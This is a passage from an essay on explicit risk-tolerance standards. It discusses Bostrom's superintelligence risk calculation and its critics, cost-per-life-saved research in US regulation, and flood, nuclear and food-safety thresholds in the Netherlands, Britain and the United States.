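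Bostrom's surgery comparison turns a taboo tradeoff into a tragic one, much as the drug company in McGraw and colleagues' experiments did when it said that a price rise would pay for research. Unlike the company, Bostrom shows the calculation behind his comparison, so readers can check its assumptions. The comparison also includes the option of waiting for a better surgeon, which the roulette comparison leaves out.

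Bostrom's analogy between developing superintelligence and having risky surgery fits some people much better than others. His heart patient has only months to live without the operation, but the average person he considers has 40 years left. Failed surgery also kills only the patient, while superintelligence could kill everyone. A surgeon can estimate the risk from earlier operations and needs the patient's permission.

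### The argument from consent

Consent is central to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's criticism in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on Bostrom and Amodei. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which he thinks might be too much. He asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

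Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing rather than what they want. He predicts that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. The Australian survey partly supports this prediction, but only half of the respondents rejected a 1% risk, and the benefit was much smaller than the one Häggström describes.

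Consent is harder to apply to a whole population than to a surgery patient, who can refuse the operation. Any decision about superintelligence binds everyone, including those who disagree, and a majority vote would also leave out children and future generations.

A supporter of faster development could reply that the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that slowing AI is different from harming people, because we blame a death on the disease and not on the person who failed to find a cure. Another replied that a government forcibly blocking medical progress is like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. If preventing a cure counts as harm, delaying AI needs consent just as launching it does. Otherwise only launching does, and Häggström's argument is much stronger.

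People can give informed consent to superintelligence only if they know roughly how large the risk is, so Häggström's proposal would require someone to publish an estimate and ask the public to accept that level of risk.

### Outrage and disagreement

Some reactions to Bostrom's paper resembled moral outrage. Häggström said he was infuriated and found the case for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also inferred a "shockingly elitist mindset" from Bostrom's silence on consent. In the online discussion, one critic compared reasoning only about existing people to a sociopath's outlook.

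But angry people can also have good arguments. One way to separate the two is to consider whether changing the model would satisfy the critic. Several objections pass this test:

- **Future generations.** Many people care whether humanity continues. Adding that to the model would probably lower the acceptable risk a great deal.
- **Other routes to longer life.** Bostrom calculates what would happen if death rates fell without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. A commenter pointed out that a good chance of it could change his conclusions.
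- **Fates worse than death.** The models treat death as the worst outcome. Others worried that a few powerful people could use AI to dominate or torment everyone else.

In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Another objection came from a commenter who called the second deal horrible and argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have children. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the expected results are the same. Growiec and Prettner make a criticism of Jones similar to the commenter's.

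He also denied having offered 97% as an "acceptable" risk. On its assumptions, the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and he had built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. The correction is fair, because a sensible person would look for a safer option long before the risk reached the break-even point. But the critic's reading is understandable, because the paper's table of break-even values is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

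Häggström doesn't accept the defence that Bostrom was only exploring one moral view. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations. His objection looks a little like the mere contemplation effect, but he also has a practical worry that Amodei and other decision-makers will use the paper to justify moving faster. In a 2016 book, he was similarly uneasy about an earlier Bostrom calculation that gave enormous value to tiny reductions in existential risk. That calculation favoured caution, so he distrusts such numbers as a guide to policy whether they favour caution or speed.

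One commenter who praised Bostrom's paper predicted that it would be unpopular because it broke a "major taboo" in the AI safety community against admitting that a pause could lead to the deaths of people alive now. By this account, the community treats humanity's long-term future as sacred and dislikes weighing it against medical progress that could help people alive today.

The discussion gives only limited support to that charge. People criticised the paper harshly, but many engaged with its assumptions in detail, and one replied that members of the community worry about their own parents and children as much as about distant generations. If a taboo had been the main cause, we would expect critics to refuse the comparison altogether, but most argued that Bostrom had left things out of it. However, these people chose to comment, and they know far more about the subject than the public does.

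### Compton's three in a million

A much earlier and stricter limit concerned the first atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists working on the American project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and published his account in 1959. As she told it, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

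If Compton did set a limit of about three in a million, he was one of the few people in charge of a dangerous technology to name the highest acceptable chance of destroying the world. Bostrom's break-even figure of 97% is about 320,000 times higher, though Compton's limit was a threshold for stopping work, and Bostrom did not recommend proceeding at a 97% risk.

It isn't clear that Compton ever used such a limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later rejected the story, insisting that there had never been a probability of three in a million because igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Compton's memoir, published three years before Buck's article, gives no such figure. He wrote that the bomb must never be built unless the scientists firmly concluded that it could not set off the air or the sea.

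The two versions may describe different things. Whether a particular explosion can ignite the air is a yes-or-no question of physics, but scientists can still be unsure that their calculation is correct. A limit of three in a million could have referred to that uncertainty. AI developers have a harder problem because they have no comparable calculation to check.

The public could not react to Compton's standard, whatever it was, before the first test in 1945, because the project was secret. The people who would have died did not know that anyone had considered the risk.

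## Evidence on what unstated tradeoffs cost

A company that never compares its risks on one scale can waste lives and money without noticing. Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on a filter that prevents one expected death and turns down a $1 million security upgrade that would prevent ten. Choosing the upgrade instead would save nine more lives and $9 million. The company will notice this only if someone calculates each measure's cost per life saved, and people who find that calculation improper may never do it.

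Leaving the acceptable level of risk unstated could cause other harms. A company that can't defend any particular level of risk may spend heavily on eliminating one small danger. Its standards may also loosen unnoticed because there is no earlier figure to compare them with. And outsiders can't argue that a limit is too high if they have never seen it. The best evidence on the first two problems comes from American health and safety policy, where researchers could count costs and lives.

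### The price of a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis collected published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

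Tengs gave examples in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank:

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors advising pregnant smokers to quit | Saves money | 80% |
| Sickle cell screening for Black newborns | $236 | 80% |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | About 55% |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3% |
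| Radiation controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | 100% |

A fifth of pregnant smokers did not receive advice that would have paid for itself, while every phosphorus plant had controls that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved.

The team had national figures for 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. They calculated that spending the same money on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life first would have saved 1.23 million years.

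Tengs also compared several rules for spending $210 million on a sample of ten measures. The existing pattern of spending saved 7,645 years of life, and funding the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 9,325. The cruder rule of starting with whatever affected the most people would still have saved 8,999. In this sample, much of the loss came from not following a consistent rule, though ten selected measures aren't enough to establish that any rule is better than none.

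### Heinzerling's criticism and the reply

Tengs and Graham (1996) calculated that moving the money to better uses would save 60,200 more lives a year, and this result made the research famous. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder". The law professor Heinzerling (2002) argued in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that the figure was unreliable and that Graham had used it misleadingly to attack regulation.

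Her most damaging point was that much of the money may never have been spent. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as unused, so it must have counted at least 59 controls that EPA never imposed as partly or fully in use. Cancelling those controls would free no real money for other programmes. The costliest measure in the 1995 study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that EPA never proposed.

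This problem also weakens another of Tengs's conclusions, that regulators were no more likely to adopt cost-effective rules than wasteful ones. EPA often rejected controls because they cost too much. Counting those controls as adopted would hide regulators' preference for cost-effective rules.

Heinzerling also objected that the researchers ignored nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, though preventing these is among the main reasons for controlling pollution. She objected, too, that they discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about one-eighth of a year. At that rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now would matter less than one death today, which makes the method a poor guide to existential risk.

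Heinzerling showed that regulation accounted for little of the possible gain. More than half came from medicine, and less than 2% came from moving money around within the EPA. The headline figure of 60,000 deaths is therefore very weak evidence of whether environmental regulators were wasting money.

*A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (Tengs, 2002) answered each criticism. According to *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (Heinzerling, 2002), Tengs said that experts had judged some companies to be using the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complained that Tengs still had not identified those controls. Tengs also pointed out that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, and that an expert panel on health economics supported discounting. On the misuse of the research, Tengs had told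 the Senate that the papers were not about EPA, which is hard to reconcile with what Graham had been saying about them.

The figure of 60,200 lives is too uncertain to rely on, but large differences also appear in research that excludes rules nobody adopted. Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, examined 76 regulations that the federal government issued between 1967 and 2001 and found wide gaps in cost-effectiveness. Rules on safety and heart disease generally did better than rules on cancer. Morrall also told critics of an earlier version that most of their specific objections rested on mistakes and misrepresentations.

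Wide gaps in cost per life saved don't by themselves prove waste. In *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a rule on safer steering columns cost about $100,000 per life saved, in 1984 dollars. A government willing to pay $5 million per life should adopt both that rule and one that costs $4 million per life. Money is wasted when a cheap measure is left undone while an expensive one is funded, as with the smoking advice and the phosphorus plants.

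### Paying to reach zero

People also tend to prefer eliminating a small risk to reducing a large one by more, which psychologists call zero-risk bias. In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther asked respondents to rank clean-up plans for two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two of the plans each prevented six cases across both sites. A third prevented only five, including all four at the second site, but 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

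Viscusi, Magat and Huber found a similar preference among shoppers in 1987. Shoppers would pay more to remove the last of the risk from a household chemical than to cut the risk by the same amount from a higher level. This can be rational, because someone who knows a product is completely safe can stop worrying and stop taking precautions. That reason applies less well to the waste sites, where choosing the third plan meant one more person got cancer every year.

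Neither experiment tested whether a taboo causes the bias. A taboo could strengthen it, because an official who eliminates a risk has no remaining risk to defend. Under the Delaney clause, American law once allowed no amount of some cancer-causing food additives.

The federal Superfund programme for cleaning up hazardous waste shows how expensive this preference can be. In 1986 Congress told EPA to favour permanent clean-ups over containing the waste. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, Hamilton and Viscusi studied 150 sites and found that half posed a risk of less than one-tenth of a cancer case each. Clean-ups would prevent some cancer at 145 of the sites, but at 101 of those they would cost more than $100 million per case prevented. EPA based its decisions on the danger to someone living on the site, but only 14 of the sites had residents.

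These figures probably understate the benefits, because Hamilton and Viscusi had little data on harms other than cancer. A critic in *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that nervous system damage from lead is often the main concern at mining sites, which are some of the most expensive to clean.

EPA's preference for permanent cleanups also had limits. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper analysed decisions at over 100 sites and found that EPA preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place. At larger sites, it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million extra for burning.

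### Taboo, law, politics or ignorance

If a taboo on pricing lives were the main cause of extravagant rules, we might expect the most extravagant ones where the law forbids regulators to consider costs. Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save* describes a study that bears on this. George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper worked out how much EPA had been willing to make society pay to prevent one case of cancer:

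| What EPA was regulating | What the law said about costs | Implied value of preventing one cancer case (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Weigh them against benefits | $49 million |
| Pesticides, for workers who apply them | Weigh them against benefits | $52 million |
| Hazardous air pollutants | Ignore them | $15 million |

EPA accepted higher costs when the law told it to weigh them. All three figures are high compared with the value of about $5 million per life implied by workers' choices about dangerous jobs. Some of the gap may exist because people exposed to asbestos often didn't know about the exposure or choose it.

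The legal ban did matter once a court enforced it. In 1987, judges ruled that EPA had to reach an acceptable level of risk from air pollutants before it considered costs. From then on, EPA always regulated a source if the most exposed person faced a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. Below that level, the implied value stayed at $15 million.

Such bans are unusual, however. Graham notes in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that most laws don't specify whether regulators may weigh costs and benefits. He reviewed regulations at the White House, and he argues that weighing the two helped him defend life-saving rules as well as block bad ones.

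Politics explains part of the waste at Superfund sites. Congress wanted permanent clean-ups partly because it suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters. *Are Risk Regulators Rational* (1999), a study of 130 sites, found that political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely explained the level of safety regulators aimed for at a site. Political factors most strongly influenced the cost per cancer case prevented in the most wasteful clean-ups. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* attributes the waste to both the legislation and the way regulators applied it.

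Analysts also disagree about what a measure achieves. The 1995 study contains two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. Some of the apparent inconsistency between measures may come from errors in such estimates. No one controls the whole budget, either. If the government dropped its rules for phosphorus plants, the plants' owners would keep the savings, and the money would not go to hospitals for screening newborns.

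None of this research measures how much of the inconsistency a taboo causes. Doctors' failure to give smoking advice is hard to attribute to a taboo, since a doctor who forgets to give it hasn't refused to put a price on a life. OSHA's refusal to value lives in 1982 is a clearer case, but it involves only one regulation.

A better test would compare agencies that state a value of life with agencies that don't. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, offers partial evidence. Agencies with explicit figures had recently begun to settle on $1–2 million per life, though EPA staff had used anything from $400,000 to $7 million. A stated value can also be a bad one. Of 24 cost-benefit studies that Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed, 15 valued a life by the person's lost earnings. Agencies that published their figures still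 disagreed, but other people could see and debate the disagreement.

### Working out a tolerance from a decision

ACUS points out that outsiders can infer an agency's unstated value of life from a rule's cost and the lives it saves, and Chevalier made this kind of inference for asteroid defence. The same reasoning can place limits on what an AI company must believe or value.

Suppose that a developer could delay a powerful model for safety work, and that the delay would cost $5 billion. This cost is invented. The United States has about 340 million people, and we can value each life at $10 million. Cutting the chance that everyone in the country dies by one in a million prevents 340 expected deaths, so it is worth $3.4 billion. The delay is worth its cost if it reduces the risk by at least

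$5 billion / (340 million × $10 million) = 1.5 in a million.

A developer that refuses the delay therefore acts as if the delay would reduce the risk by less than about 1.5 in a million, or as if it did not bear the loss. The second possibility makes an enormous difference:

| Losses the developer counts | Smallest cut in risk worth $5 billion |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people at $10 million each | 1 in 16 million |
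| 340 million Americans at $10 million each | 1.5 in a million |
| Only the company's own value, say $500 billion | 1 in 100 |

Even without a taboo, a company that considers only its shareholders would turn down a delay that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, because it has an incentive to ignore everyone else's losses.

If we know what the developer believed, we can also infer the value it put on a life. Suppose its staff expected the delay to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. That would prevent 34,000 expected deaths for $5 billion, or about $147,000 each. If the developer refused to delay, it would be valuing each life at less than that, and so below the $200,000 that Ford and General Motors used in the 1970s.

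The developer might have other reasons to refuse. If the delay also postponed cures that would save 1,000 people, its full cost would be $15 billion, and the delay would have to cut the risk by 4.4 in a million to justify that cost. The developer might also expect a rival to release a similar model anyway, so that its own delay would achieve little. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

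Refusing a delay also shows only how much the developer would give up to reduce the risk, not how much total risk it accepts. A company facing a 10% chance of catastrophe could refuse the same delay as one facing a 0.001% chance. To infer a company's risk tolerance, we need to know what risk estimate its decision-makers had. If a board released one model after assessors put the risk at 1% and held back a similar model at 3%, its tolerance was probably between those two figures.

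Van Houtven and Cropper compared the cost of banning each of 31 asbestos products with the number of cancer cases the ban would prevent. They then looked for the cost per case prevented that best separated the products EPA banned from those it did not ban. That figure was $49 million, but no single figure fitted every decision.

Their work on air pollutants shows how the method can mislead. When they analysed all 40 decisions together, the implied value of preventing a cancer case was $153 million. When they took the 1987 court ruling into account, it fell to $15 million. The larger figure came from mixing decisions that weighed cost with decisions in which cost no longer counted. An estimate based on an AI company's decisions could be just as misleading if the company changed its policy partway through, for example after a rival's release triggered a marginal risk clause.

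Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks could provide a limit in the other direction. If the company published what the delay cost, outsiders could work out how much the delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. But Anthropic might have chosen the delay partly for other benefits, such as better security for its trade secrets.

### Which distortions have appeared in AI

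Companies have changed their written standards, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies publish what they changed and why. Companies may now accept more danger than before, but that is only an inference from the revisions.

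Outsiders have also been unable to contest companies' risk limits. METR could dispute whether Anthropic's evidence supported a rating of "very low", but it had no maximum acceptable rating to challenge. Scrutiny inside companies may be weak too. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

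In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers have taken over the decision of how much risk to accept, which belongs to democratic institutions. In their account of how nuclear engineers developed risk analysis, technical experts were supposed to estimate the danger and leave society to decide how much to accept. They warn that letting developers do both will lead to a race to the bottom in military AI, though this is so far only a prediction.

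There is much less evidence that AI companies protect people unequally from similar risks. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most score near zero on looking for unknown ones. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly describe research the companies hope to do. This may be a poor use of safety money, or it may reflect how little anyone knows about preventing those harms. Jones's spending estimate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it rests on assumptions about how effective the spending is. No one has shown zero-risk bias in an AI company's decisions.

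Researchers could study EPA's choices this way because the agency had recorded the cost and expected benefit of the options it rejected as well as those it adopted. An AI company could keep a similar record of the safeguards and delays it considers, with a rough range for how much each would reduce the risk. Its staff could then check, without first agreeing on the value of a life, whether the company had rejected cheap measures while paying for worse ones.

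## Case histories from flood protection, nuclear power, food and medicine

A few governments have publicly stated how much risk to life they accept, or how much they will pay to reduce it. The Dutch did so for floods, Britain and the United States for nuclear power, and England for medicines. The United States also replaced a flat ban on cancer-causing pesticides in some foods with a limit. None of these cases had a control group, and disasters, court rulings and money usually also influenced the outcome.

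### How high to build a Dutch dike

In February 1953 the North Sea broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood seen at that spot. This rule let people think of a well-built dike as safe. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides and found that the chance of a flood fell as its height rose but showed no sign of reaching zero. Every dike therefore had some chance of failing, and somebody had to decide how small that chance should be.

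After the flood, the government's Delta Committee gave the problem to a mathematician, David van Dantzig, who published his answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). He looked for the height at which the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods was lowest. In its simplest form, his calculation uses these symbols:

- *X* is the number of metres to add to the dike, and *k* is the cost per metre.
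- *p*₀ is the present yearly chance of a flood, and *V* is the value of what it would destroy.
- *α* measures how quickly the chance of a flood falls as the dike rises.
- *r* is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth.

Apart from a fixed cost for starting work, the total is

*kX* + *p*₀ × *V* × exp(−*αX*) / *r*.

It is lowest when another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

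*X* = (1/*α*) × ln(*α* × *p*₀ × *V* / (*r* × *k*)).

Van Dantzig's most cautious inputs were a yearly flood chance of 1 in 263, property worth 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre, an *α* of 2.6 and an *r* of 2%. With these inputs, the formula gives an optimal increase in dike height of 1.83 metres, which would cut the yearly chance of a flood to about 1 in 31,000. His full version also accounted for the land slowly sinking.

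The property figure did not account for deaths. To value lives, Van Dantzig considered using what the state already paid to prevent deaths at railway crossings and in factories, but those amounts varied enormously and rose when a danger caught the public's attention. *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017) describes another attempt, based on the life insurance of senior civil servants who travelled by air. It gave about €45,000 per life in today's currency, enough to justify raising the dikes by 3 centimetres. Van Dantzig thought such a small increase would be technically pointless and emotionally unacceptable.

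Instead, he doubled *V* to cover deaths, social disruption and lost cultural treasures together, so nobody had to state the price of a life. He admitted that the factor of two was more or less arbitrary and said that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose it.

The formula also made the choice less contentious. Because *V* appears inside a logarithm, doubling it adds only 27 centimetres to the best height, and multiplying it by ten adds 89. Two people who disagreed tenfold about the value of everything behind a dike, including human lives, would still choose heights within a metre of each other.

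The government adopted a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for Central Holland, the most populous area, although Van Dantzig's work had supported a stricter one. For other coastal areas, the committee compared only the possible damage and ignored differences in building costs. A later commission chose 1 in 1,250 for the big rivers, partly because dike building was spoiling the landscape and partly because people usually have enough warning of a river flood to leave.

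The calculation helped to distribute flood protection, but the disaster better explains why the country paid for it. Another engineer, Johan van Veen, had warned since the 1930s that the south-western dikes were too low, without result. Similarly, a 1901 draft law to close off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet, set out the costs and benefits, but parliament approved the work only in 1918, after a storm surge had killed 51 people and the First World War had shown the value of extra farmland.

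The standards also had a technical flaw. They covered only water rising above a dike's design level, but a dike can fail before that, for instance when water seeps underneath it. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes that river dikes designed for 1 in 1,250 a year often had an actual chance of failure nearer 1 in 100. For decades, the published figure greatly overstated the safety of people living behind those dikes.

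### The same minimum for everyone

In 2008 a second Delta Committee called for standards ten times as strict everywhere, because the population and economy had grown so much since 1953. But researchers commissioned by the government found that only three regions needed stricter standards, which would cost €3.7 billion instead of €11.5 billion (Eijgenraam et al., 2014, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*).

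This time the analysts did put a monetary value on a life, about €6 million, based on a survey of people in flood-prone areas. The figure for a death on the road was €2.5 million. People seem to demand more protection from a danger they cannot control and expect the government to manage. Some critics wanted to rely less on technical calculations, or to base the standards on the number of likely deaths. The team spent a lot of time explaining its assumptions to water authorities and officials. In 2012 parliament unanimously asked for a proposal based on the three regions, and the chairman of the second Delta Committee later accepted the conclusion too.

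The resulting law took effect in 2017. It limits each person's chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year, wherever they live behind the main dikes. ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, explains the calculation in its guide to the standards:

individual risk = chance of a flood × share of those present who die × share who have not left.

In a large, deep polder, a flood might kill 1% of those present. If nobody left in time, the yearly chance of a flood would then have to be at most 1 in 1,000. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, a flood might kill 10%, so the limit would be 1 in 10,000.

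This minimum determines the standard for about a third of the dikes. Elsewhere, a cost-benefit analysis that values each death at €6.7 million can require more protection, and so can the danger of a single flood killing very many people. The analysis can therefore make a standard stricter than the minimum but never looser. The resulting standards are still far from zero risk. According to ENW's guide, the chance of a flood killing at least 1,000 people was about 1 in 5,000 a year.

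The government must review the standards every twelve years, and the first review has tested whether the public will accept a looser one. In a January 2026 letter to parliament, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), the infrastructure ministry announced that it planned to relax the standard for the dikes on the island of Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. New simulations had predicted fewer deaths, and experts now assumed that 50–60% of people on the islands would get out in time, rather than none. Under the formula, the new evacuation assumption alone justifies only about doubling the permitted flood chance, so most of the tenfold increase must come from the lower death estimates and from rounding.

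Islanders protested, and members of parliament asked how much money the government was saving on their safety. In his answers, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the minister said there was no saving because the money would reduce flood risk elsewhere. He also said the islanders' basic protection had not changed, since their chance of dying would still be no higher than 1 in 100,000.

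This reframing weighs safety against safety instead of against money, as the ones that worked in the laboratory did. It is also accurate if the money goes to other dikes. But it did not end the dispute. In June the ministry said in *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) that it would not reopen the method. It did agree to help the islands write emergency plans and to compare the cost of those plans with that of stronger dikes before making the change final.

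The Netherlands has not fully funded the work needed to meet its explicit flood standard, though having the standard lets everyone see how far behind the country is. Every main dike must comply by 2050, but only 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that need strengthening did so by January 2026. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported that the ministry expected the work to cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion, while the government had set aside €12.6 billion. In its Deltaprogramma, the government expects the share of people with the basic level of protection to rise only from 80% in 2020 to 83% in 2030. In September 2026 the official in charge of the programme said that spending on water had to at least double, from 1% to 2% of GDP (DutchNews, 2026).

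Dutch politics may explain part of the success. Local water boards have shared the cost of dikes for centuries, and governments there are used to consulting experts and interest groups until most of them agree. The evacuation of 250,000 people in 1995, when rivers nearly overflowed, also kept floods on voters' minds. Another country that copied the formula might not get the same consent.

### Nuclear power in Britain and the United States

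Britain's nuclear regulators had long relied on the legal duty to reduce risk as far as "reasonably practicable", a phrase a court had interpreted in a 1949 coal mine case. Engineers had numerical targets for reactor design, but no official document set out for the public what level of danger the government would tolerate.

That changed because of a planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield heard evidence for more than two years and in 1987 recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk for public debate. The regulator published them in 1988, including its upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and its broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. It revised the guidelines in 1992, after another inquiry, and proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near new nuclear stations. In 2001 it extended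 the general approach to other industries.

The document's main achievement was to give regulators and companies a lasting shared vocabulary. The government approved Sizewell B in 1987, a year before the document appeared, so its publication cannot explain that decision. It did not start a building boom either, because the cost of nuclear power put investors off when the government privatised the electricity industry. Sizewell B is still the newest working reactor in Britain.

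The British limits leave most decisions to judgement. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that numerical thresholds matter less there than the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable. The regulator judges each site separately, so two plants can have different safeguards. This flexibility helps the system adapt to new evidence, but outsiders find it hard to predict what the regulator will demand. A 2025 review for the British government concluded that nuclear regulation had become too cautious and too expensive.

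In the United States, the engineer Chauncey Starr had already suggested limits for nuclear power. Khlaaf and West recount that he wanted nobody's yearly risk of death to exceed 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of everyday life, and designers to aim for 1 in 100 million. But for many years the regulator mainly checked whether plants followed detailed engineering rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised to say more clearly how safe a plant had to be. It published proposals, tested them for two years and adopted its safety goals in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster.

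The goals compare nuclear risk with risks that people already face. For someone living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other accident. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. A limit stated as a small share of existing risk is easier to accept than a number of permitted deaths, even when both describe the same danger.

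Engineers cannot observe such small risks directly, so the regulator also uses limits on damage to the reactor. Behrens and Özcan give them as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the second as 1 in 100,000. The commission suggested the stricter figure in 1986, but its staff could not agree on a workable definition of a large release and later used the looser figure for early releases from existing plants. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* also points out that regulators still rely on conversions from 1980s background death rates, which have since changed.

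Once a plant met the goals, the commission could ask whether another safety upgrade was worth its cost. It published a dollar value for avoiding radiation exposure, and from 1995 it based that figure on $3 million per life. A federal court had ruled in 1987 that cost must not influence the basic level of protection. American nuclear law, like the later Dutch law, therefore sets a minimum level of protection regardless of cost and weighs costs against benefits above that minimum.

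American nuclear plants became more reliable after the 1986 safety goals, but the goals may not be the reason. In 1979 operators had founded an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and the regulator had ordered many improvements right after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had also stopped ordering new reactors years before the goals appeared, so there was no new generation of plants whose public reception could be used to judge the goals.

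### A ban on any cancer-causing additive

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The rule, known as the Delaney clause, treated freedom from cancer much as people treat a sacred value. It affected few substances at first, but then chemists learned to detect much smaller traces, and animal tests identified more carcinogens.

The clause applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, such as tomato paste, but a different law let EPA weigh risks against benefits for raw food. EPA also tended to apply the ban to new pesticides while older ones stayed on the market. The agency could therefore reject a new fungicide with a tiny estimated risk and leave farmers using an older, more dangerous one.

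In 1987 a National Research Council committee called this "the Delaney paradox" and recommended a single negligible-risk standard for old and new pesticides in both raw and processed food. The committee defended permitting a small risk on safety grounds, arguing that the supposedly absolute ban was exposing people to more cancer risk.

EPA adopted the idea in 1988 and began to permit residues with a lifetime cancer risk below about 1 in a million. Environmental and consumer groups sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the law's wording allowed no exceptions, so EPA could not create one by changing its policy.

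In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, with no opposing votes in the House. The new law required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from the residues. That phrase contains no probability, but the committee report explaining the bill gave a number, a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million. The law also required EPA to add a tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data justified a smaller one, and to review about 9,700 existing residue limits within ten years.

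Legislators had a respectable argument in the paradox, but farmers and manufacturers had an urgent reason to compromise because the court ruling would otherwise have forced EPA to ban many common uses. Environmental groups obtained the protection for children. A 1993 scientific report had warned that existing rules neglected infants' diets. Both parties also wanted achievements before the 1996 election. The unanimous vote therefore does not show that everyone had come to accept a small cancer risk.

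By 2006 the EPA had reviewed nearly all of the old limits and recommended revoking about a third. Companies had already abandoned many of the uses those limits covered, and the most important restrictions concerned chemicals that damage the nervous system, not carcinogens. Any gain in safety probably came more from the reviews and the margin for children than from accepting a one-in-a-million risk.

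The Delaney clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, though the agency explained that this happens through a process that does not occur in people. Dyes are easy to give up, so applying the absolute rule to them does little harm. The clause no longer covers pesticides, which had powerful defenders and where the rule had visibly reduced safety.

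### A price for a year of healthy life

Before 1999, local health authorities in England decided separately which expensive drugs to buy, so a patient's treatment could depend on their postcode. The government created NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service (NHS), partly to end this. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in perfect health or two years at half of full health.

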